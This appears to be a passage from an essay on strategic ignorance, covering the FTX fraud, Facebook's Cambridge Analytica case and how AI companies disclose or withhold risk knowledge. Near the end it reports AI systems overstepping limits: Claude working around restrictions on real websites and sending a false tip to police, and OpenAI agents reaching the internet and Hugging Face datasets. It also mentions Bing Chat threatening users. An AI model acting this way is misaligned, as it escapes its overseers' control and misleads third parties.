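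None of these people could have warned of the fraud for which Bankman-Fried went to prison, because FTX did not exist yet and prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019. The people who complained told TIME that they had not reported specific crimes or foreseen anything on this scale. Halperin (2023), one of the lawyers who later investigated the movement's links to FTX, points out that the three executives who had pleaded guilty testified at the trial that only they and Bankman-Fried knew about the fraud.

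Still, bad character is harder to separate from fraud than the movement's defenders sometimes suggest. One commenter on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* argues that lying to investors is close to being fraud by definition, and treats Alameda's habit of keeping all its money in one pool as another sign of fraud. Someone else replies that a firm trading on its own account would normally have a single pool, and that the mess suggested incompetence. This explains the pooled money but not the alleged lies. Nobody has established whether MacAskill, Beckstead or Karnofsky saw the 2018 document itself or heard only a milder version of its contents.

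At least one person who left remembers things differently. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, this former employee thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive, but says he let staff advise recruits against joining and paid the writer for shares that had never been put in writing. The writer accepts that Alameda's poor accounting made poor accounting at FTX predictable, and says they could have forecast this better.

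### The investors

Bankman-Fried falsified business records to deceive his investors. In *FTX Benefited From a Suspension of Disbelief*, Burgess and Hughes (2022) nevertheless doubted that backers such as Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan were the unwitting victims they appeared to be.

There is good evidence that some of those who missed the fraud were careless. In September 2022, Sequoia published an admiring profile of Bankman-Fried that describes its partners typing praise to one another during his video pitch while he played a computer game. FTX's audits also gave less protection than outsiders may have assumed. According to a commenter under *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, the auditors had not been hired to examine FTX's internal controls, and the law did not require this for a private company.

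It is much harder to argue that investors gained by not asking, because an investor who misses a fraud usually loses the whole stake. But a fund that asks awkward questions may lose a popular deal to a rival that doesn't, and a fund that expects to sell its shares soon may not care what happens afterwards. FTX's customers used a version of the second argument when they sued several investors, alleging that the investors knew about the fraud and hid it in the hope of selling after a stock market listing. Another commenter under the same post, who had skimmed the complaint, found no specific evidence of what the investors knew and thought sloppy checks far more likely. On this evidence, carelessness explains the investors' conduct better than strategy does.

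### The movement's leaders

Unlike investors, grantees had not put up any money. In the pricing example from the previous section, refusing to test a product was profitable whenever the liability for an ignorant seller was lower than the profit. By that rule, a charity that has to return exactly what it received breaks even, before legal bills and damage to its reputation. This is roughly what happened to Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022 (Robinson, 2023, *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*). But a charity that never expected to repay a grant had less reason than an investor to check where the money came from.

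Even so, the evidence that these leaders were deceived about the fraud is strong. The law firm Mintz, which Effective Ventures commissioned to investigate, conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the organisation had known. In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), MacAskill said that, as far as he could tell, "there weren't clues I should have spotted".

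The best support for him is that other people kept their own money on FTX. By his account, they included one of the people who had left Alameda in 2018, who kept most of his life savings there, and employees close to the inner circle, who kept large sums. They probably would not have done so if they had suspected theft.

MacAskill did ask once whether anything was wrong at FTX. He asked Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, in September 2022, after hearing that the company was raising money in the Middle East. Singh said no, but later pleaded guilty to fraud.

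MacAskill also recommended Bankman-Fried to other people, and refusing to vouch for someone takes much less evidence than accusing him of a crime. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce the two men. Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" By then MacAskill had heard former colleagues describe Bankman-Fried as reckless, and he now says the 2018 dispute foreshadowed what came later.

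Accounts also differ on how MacAskill handled that dispute. He says he took no side and was mostly in touch with the people who left. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, told TIME that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side" and had in effect threatened Mac Aulay. MacAskill says he remembers the conversation being about something else. He also says he contacted the person concerned, who did not think he had meant to intimidate anyone.

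A person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME, "If [Bankman-Fried] wasn't super wealthy, nobody would have given him another chance." The dates complicate this explanation. In 2018 Alameda was in trouble and MacAskill thought it might be a "big folly project", so there was no fortune to protect by dismissing the complaints. However, the firm planned to give half its profits to the movement. In 2019 Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which has not explained why. By the end of 2021 he was a billionaire, Beckstead was running his foundation and MacAskill was about to become an unpaid adviser to it.

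Comparing Bankman-Fried before and after he became rich, under the same suspicions, doesn't settle the question, because his wealth changed two things at once. It gave the leaders a reason to want the warnings to be wrong, and it also seemed to show that the warnings were wrong. MacAskill recalls that former Alameda staff looked at the companies' success, and at the venture capital firms that had vetted them, and decided either that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured.

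That is very close to what McGoey described in 2020. People took a man's fortune as evidence about his character, and they didn't need a strategy to make that mistake. MacAskill's explanation of the fraud also overlaps with McGoey's argument. He draws on Eugene Soltes's book *Why They Do It* to argue that white-collar criminals rarely act out of calculation and mostly go wrong because nobody corrects them. McGoey argues that successful people escape feedback that would reveal their ignorance.

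The reliance on venture capital firms also shows how each group could take another group's trust in FTX as evidence that someone had checked the company. In a forum discussion under *A personal statement on FTX*, one member calls it unfair to expect grant recipients to outguess professional investors. Another answers that MacAskill and the Future Fund's leaders knew more about Bankman-Fried's personality. Both are right, because the investors were better placed to demand the accounts and the movement's leaders had heard the complaints about Bankman-Fried. This resembles the "distributed ignorance" that Heimer found in HIV clinics, except that nobody seems to have kept the two kinds of information apart on purpose.

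Official findings point to carelessness too. The Charity Commission (2024), which regulates charities in England and Wales, found no improper conduct by the trustees of Effective Ventures' British arm. But it found that two of them had connections with the FTX Foundation, that it was not always clear which body they were acting for, and that the charity had no formal process for identifying conflicts of interest.

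The case therefore only partly meets McGoey's definition. Not knowing whether Bankman-Fried had changed since 2018 was useful to anyone who wanted his money, and the leaders could have investigated that question more easily than FTX's accounts. They had been warned, and by 2022 they had a motive to leave the question open. But there is no evidence that they left it open *because* of the money beyond the former colleague's remark to TIME, which is an informed opinion.

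### After the collapse

Bankman-Fried himself made the clearest attempt at an ignorance alibi. He told interviewers in late 2022 that he had not knowingly mixed customers' funds with Alameda's, and a balance sheet he circulated listed $8 billion under a "hidden, poorly labeled" account. The former Alameda employee who replied to TIME notes that people often cover up fraud by claiming incompetence. Bankman-Fried's alibi failed because three people who knew the truth testified against him.

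The movement's leaders mostly said nothing for more than a year. MacAskill writes that his lawyers opposed his speaking in public. He also writes that Mintz suggested it might resign if he published a draft blog post, because his account could influence other witnesses. He also feared lawsuits against himself and others. Effective Ventures then published Mintz's main finding but not the details, citing legal privilege and the confidentiality of people who had not agreed to publication.

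These are ordinary legal precautions and do not imply guilt. They are also deliberate acts that keep the public from knowing something, partly to limit liability. That makes them closer to McGoey's defensive strategic ignorance than anything the leaders are known to have done before the collapse. But McGoey distinguishes strategic ignorance from secrecy, and withholding findings one already has is secrecy.

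The finding that Effective Ventures published is about knowledge of the crime, which few critics had alleged. It leaves open who heard the earlier warnings and what they did about them. Robinson acknowledged that knowledge of the crime was not the only concern, and the organisation's chief executive later wrote in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that it had made mistakes that harmed the community. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from Effective Ventures' board over the organisation's handling of FTX, says in a statement quoted in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* that some leaders ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried. She calls for an external investigation with published results.

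## Do technology and AI companies benefit from what is not known?

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. De Villiers (2025), in *Ignorantics*, asks whether the ignorance Zuckerberg claimed was a real oversight or a way of avoiding the facts, and presents it as an example of wilful ignorance. De Villiers applies McGoey's work directly, citing her 2012 writing and the handbook she edited with Gross.

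De Villiers's article wrongly dates the hearings to 2016 and wrongly says that Zuckerberg declined to acknowledge wrongdoing. He told senators that it was his mistake and apologised. Facebook's conduct before the hearings fits the theory better. In December 2015 it learned that an app developer had passed the data to Cambridge Analytica. It told the firm to delete the data, accepted the firm's word that it had, and considered the matter closed. Facebook could have demanded an audit but did not, and not knowing whether the data still existed was useful to it.

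Facebook knew about the original misuse and concealed it. In 2019 it paid $100 million to settle a charge by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had described such misuse to investors as merely possible for more than two years after learning that it had happened.

### Records that a court could read

Most writers who make similar arguments about AI do not cite McGoey. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, for example, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) come close to the defensive use of ignorance that she describes. They note that parties to an American lawsuit can demand each other's internal documents, so a jury may end up reading an engineer's email about a hazard. They quote legal advice from 2016 that warns companies about this, and cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), which Ford lost after the jury heard about the company's own crash tests of the Pinto. A developer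 with no duty to keep records of danger is therefore legally safer without them.

They propose making the records compulsory. Their 15 proposed rules include internal risk assessments, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and a power for courts to compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. Sparse records would then count against the company. They accept that weak evidence can justify delaying rules about what developers may build, but argue that it is a reason to quickly adopt rules that produce evidence.

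The incentive is real, but Casper and colleagues give no example of an AI developer that followed the advice. Their nearest case is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Since Microsoft presumably learned at least part of it, this looks more like secrecy than ignorance.

Avoiding records is also different from avoiding knowledge. An engineer who phones a supervisor about a hazard instead of sending an email still knows about it, but executives further up and the engineer's successor may never hear of it. They could later say truthfully that they did not know, and there would be no document to show that they should have.

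### Algorithmic agnotology

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who once ran the White House science office, compared AI companies with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries in a 2025 lecture described in Society + Technology at UW's *Tech Policy Lab’s Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI’s agnotology* (2025). She argued that AI companies keep the public uninformed to escape accountability. She calls this practice, which is related to strategic ignorance, "algorithmic agnotology". The abstract in Harvard University's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026) credits Proctor's concept and does not mention McGoey.

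Nelson's argument depends on distinguishing epistemic uncertainty, which more research could remove, from stochastic uncertainty, which no research could. Throwing a die enough times will reveal whether it is loaded, but not what the next throw will be. Similarly, a company may be unable to predict the exact words its chatbot will produce, but it can measure how often the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Nelson accuses AI companies of blurring the two kinds of uncertainty, so that a choice to keep something obscure looks like a fact about the technology.

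The third category she has in mind is what companies already know. A post on the forum LessWrong about another of her talks, *when the black box problem becomes the default message*, gives as examples unpublished results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and internal monitoring logs. Withholding these is secrecy by McGoey's distinction. Telling the public that AI is a "black box" goes further and is strategic ignorance, because someone who believes that no answer exists won't ask to see the logs.

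It is harder to establish how often companies take that step. Researchers outside the industry also describe large models as hard to interpret, so a company that says the same may be right. The charge is strongest when someone can point to a specific measurement that the company called impossible but had already made or could easily have made.

### What the largest companies disclose

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) measured what companies say publicly about AI risks. They collected 539 annual reports, policies and other documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model coded each relevant passage against a list of 24 risks, and people checked the results. The study does not use McGoey's concept of strategic ignorance.

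Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the same is true of 62% of the largest 1,000, plus or minus eight percentage points. The top 100 most often mentioned discrimination (41 companies) and weapons and cyberattacks (35). None mentioned that AI could concentrate power in whoever controls it, or that competition could lead developers to neglect safety, although a panel of 272 experts had rated both among the most severe risks. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their designers' or users' goals.

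This pattern is roughly what strategic silence would look like, but silence in a report does not show ignorance. A company may understand a risk and leave it out, or copy a paragraph about it from a competitor without understanding it. Annual reports are also written for investors, so it isn't surprising that they concentrate on risks to the company and pass over risks to everyone else. Companies in the sectors that experts considered most vulnerable to a risk were more likely to acknowledge it. This counts against a purely strategic explanation, because those companies presumably had the most to lose by drawing attention to the risk.

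The study is better evidence of a useful unknown. Because so few companies report, outsiders can't tell a careful company that says nothing from a careless one, which benefits the careless one. Reports of safeguards don't help much either, because companies rarely explained which risk a safeguard was for. Slightly more of the top 100 described some safeguard (71) than named any risk (68). OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the sample because they were not publicly listed, so we can learn little from the results about the developers people argue about most.

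### When a search takes a minute

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a way of measuring what a company could have known, also without citing McGoey. Perrier scores each method a company has for establishing a fact by its speed and reliability:

score = (1 − *e*) ÷ (1 + *t*/*T*)

Here *e* is the chance that the method gives a wrong answer, *t* is the time it takes, and *T* is a reference time that depends on the context. If *T* is one hour and *e* is 5%, a database query that takes a minute scores 0.93, and a 160-hour archive search scores less than 0.01. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available method. If that score is above some threshold, the law would treat the company as knowing the fact.

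Declining to run an easy query could then be evidence of wilful blindness. In one of Perrier's examples, a regulator warns a financial firm about transaction patterns that suggest sanctions evasion. A compliance officer could search for them in seconds, but a manager orders the team not to run new searches until the next audit.

The manager's order matters more here than the score. Perrier keeps both parts of the *Global-Tech* test, strong suspicion and deliberate avoidance, but the formula measures only how easily the company could have found out. A large company could run millions of quick searches and has no reason to run most of them. The proposal might also reward a company for never building a good search system, although Perrier would count deliberately keeping documents out of one as evidence of blindness. Perrier has tried the method only in a simulation, with two imaginary companies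 and 62 invented documents.

Still, the idea would weaken a common alibi of executives at big organisations, that the information was buried somewhere in the files. AI tools make that claim less and less believable.

### Warnings about the future

The warning that future systems could wipe out humanity is the obvious candidate for offensive strategic ignorance in AI, since nobody can check it today. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. He thanks Proctor for help and does not mention McGoey.

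Kayser-Bril contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about much larger future dangers, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the people who built the technology can control it. His evidence is mostly about the timing of such warnings. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in developing larger models, but none of the executives among them observed it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning that AI could cause human extinction and praised the companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

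He doubts that executives agreed on this in secret and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked. That would still count as exploiting an unknown. He also attributes the extinction statement of May 2023 to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published it, and the first signatories included the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

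Later developments in European law only partly fit his account. According to Saeri and colleagues, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which cover present-day uses such as hiring, until at least December 2027. But developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the companies that supposedly wanted the distraction, must already report serious incidents.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, add two more ways the industry benefits from warnings that AI could destroy civilisation. The warnings advertise AI as very powerful, and they can justify licences and other expensive requirements that established companies can afford and smaller rivals can't. They describe fear of AI as a moral panic in reverse, spread by the people selling AI. They don't cite McGoey either. They name company leaders and investors as the main source of the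 warnings, yet their introduction mentions open letters signed by thousands of researchers and policymakers.

Kayser-Bril believes AI companies have abandoned the tobacco strategy, while Casper and colleagues believe they are using it. Casper and colleagues point out that an article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. Different companies may well use different strategies. But if playing a danger down and playing it up both count as strategy, no statement about risk could count as honest.

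Companies' actions are more informative when a warning might hurt their business. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic harm from AI. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. The companies' opposition fits poorly with the theory that they spread fear in order to be regulated. It doesn't clear OpenAI, though, because a company can benefit from talk of a vague danger and still oppose a specific law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended licensing to the Senate a year earlier.

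### Can a convenient warning be true?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) replies to a *Nature* editorial that argued that fear of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms. Price, a philosopher who helped run two Cambridge centres that study such risks, answers that many of the people warning about them are academics, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He thinks attacks on their motives should be ignored unless they affect the credibility of the advice.

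Price's main argument, about the burden of proof, is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its rubber seals could fail in the cold. NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Dismissing a warning because of who gives it can be a form of micro-ignorance.

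This is a good reason to investigate a warning, but it doesn't show that the companies repeating the warning are sincere. Price's rule is also easy to exploit, because anyone can make an unlikely danger sound important by imagining a bigger disaster. People with no shares in an AI company can still have careers that depend on the subject.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, focuses on whether the danger is real. Häggström, a mathematician, argues that machines could exceed human abilities, perhaps soon, and that nobody has a convincing plan for ensuring that they share human goals. If so, the warning deserves attention even if AI companies profit from it. Häggström grants that the heads of the leading laboratories pay "at least lip service" to safety while racing ahead. Neither he nor Price discusses McGoey.

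Some of the uncertainty is also genuine, since no company knew when transformative AI would arrive. Häggström recalls that the most detailed forecast of 2020 put the median date about 30 years away, and that by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years.

The claim that these warnings distract people from present harms is easier to test, and so far it has found little support. Häggström cites a review by Grunewald (2023), which found that attention to present-day AI ethics rose substantially after the warnings of spring 2023, although other events could explain the rise. In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, reported in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds the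 distraction claim largely unsupported. But Kayser-Bril's argument is about places like ministries and grant committees, where time and money are limited and a few officials decide what to leave out, and these findings don't settle what happens there.

### Laboratories that report on themselves

Anthropic has searched for its own failures and published them, which a company trying to avoid incriminating knowledge would be unlikely to do. In October 2026, its paper *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

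This is substantial evidence against a general charge of strategic ignorance. Anthropic looked, wrote down what it found and made the result available to any opposing lawyer. Casper and colleagues would expect the opposite from an unregulated developer. But publishing one set of findings does not show that a company publishes all of them, and a reputation for candour is valuable to a company that sells itself on safety. It was also Anthropic that described the impact as minimal. Fortune and The Business Times reported that in one case in July, a Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

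A company can also offer an ignorance alibi while disclosing what happened. In July 2026 AI agents developed by OpenAI got onto the internet and into datasets held by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published its own account, and the research organisation METR published an investigation. Luccioni and LaCroix object that talk of "rogue" agents made a company's security failure look like a quirk of the software. The defence has changed from claiming not to know what was happening to claiming that nobody could have known what the software would do. Whether this is an ignorance alibi or a fair description depends on what OpenAI's earlier tests had shown.

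### Strategy or honest uncertainty?

The best evidence that a company's ignorance is deliberate would come from comparing how hard it looks for different answers. A company that tests its model in detail on coding, where good results help sales, but never measures how often the model gives harmful advice has chosen not to know. The evidence would be stronger if an employee proposed the measurement and a manager refused. An honestly uncertain company would try to find out what it doesn't know, let outsiders check its work, and describe its model the same way to customers and courts. A company that sincerely warns about the future should be able to name evidence that would change its mind, and should keep giving the warning when a law based on it would cost the company money.

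California now requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, which offers another way to distinguish secrecy from strategic ignorance. If the first reports describe events that were already in the companies' logs, the companies had been keeping secrets, whereas companies that start keeping logs only once the law applies had probably preferred not to know. The state does not publish the reports, so for now only its officials could make the comparison.
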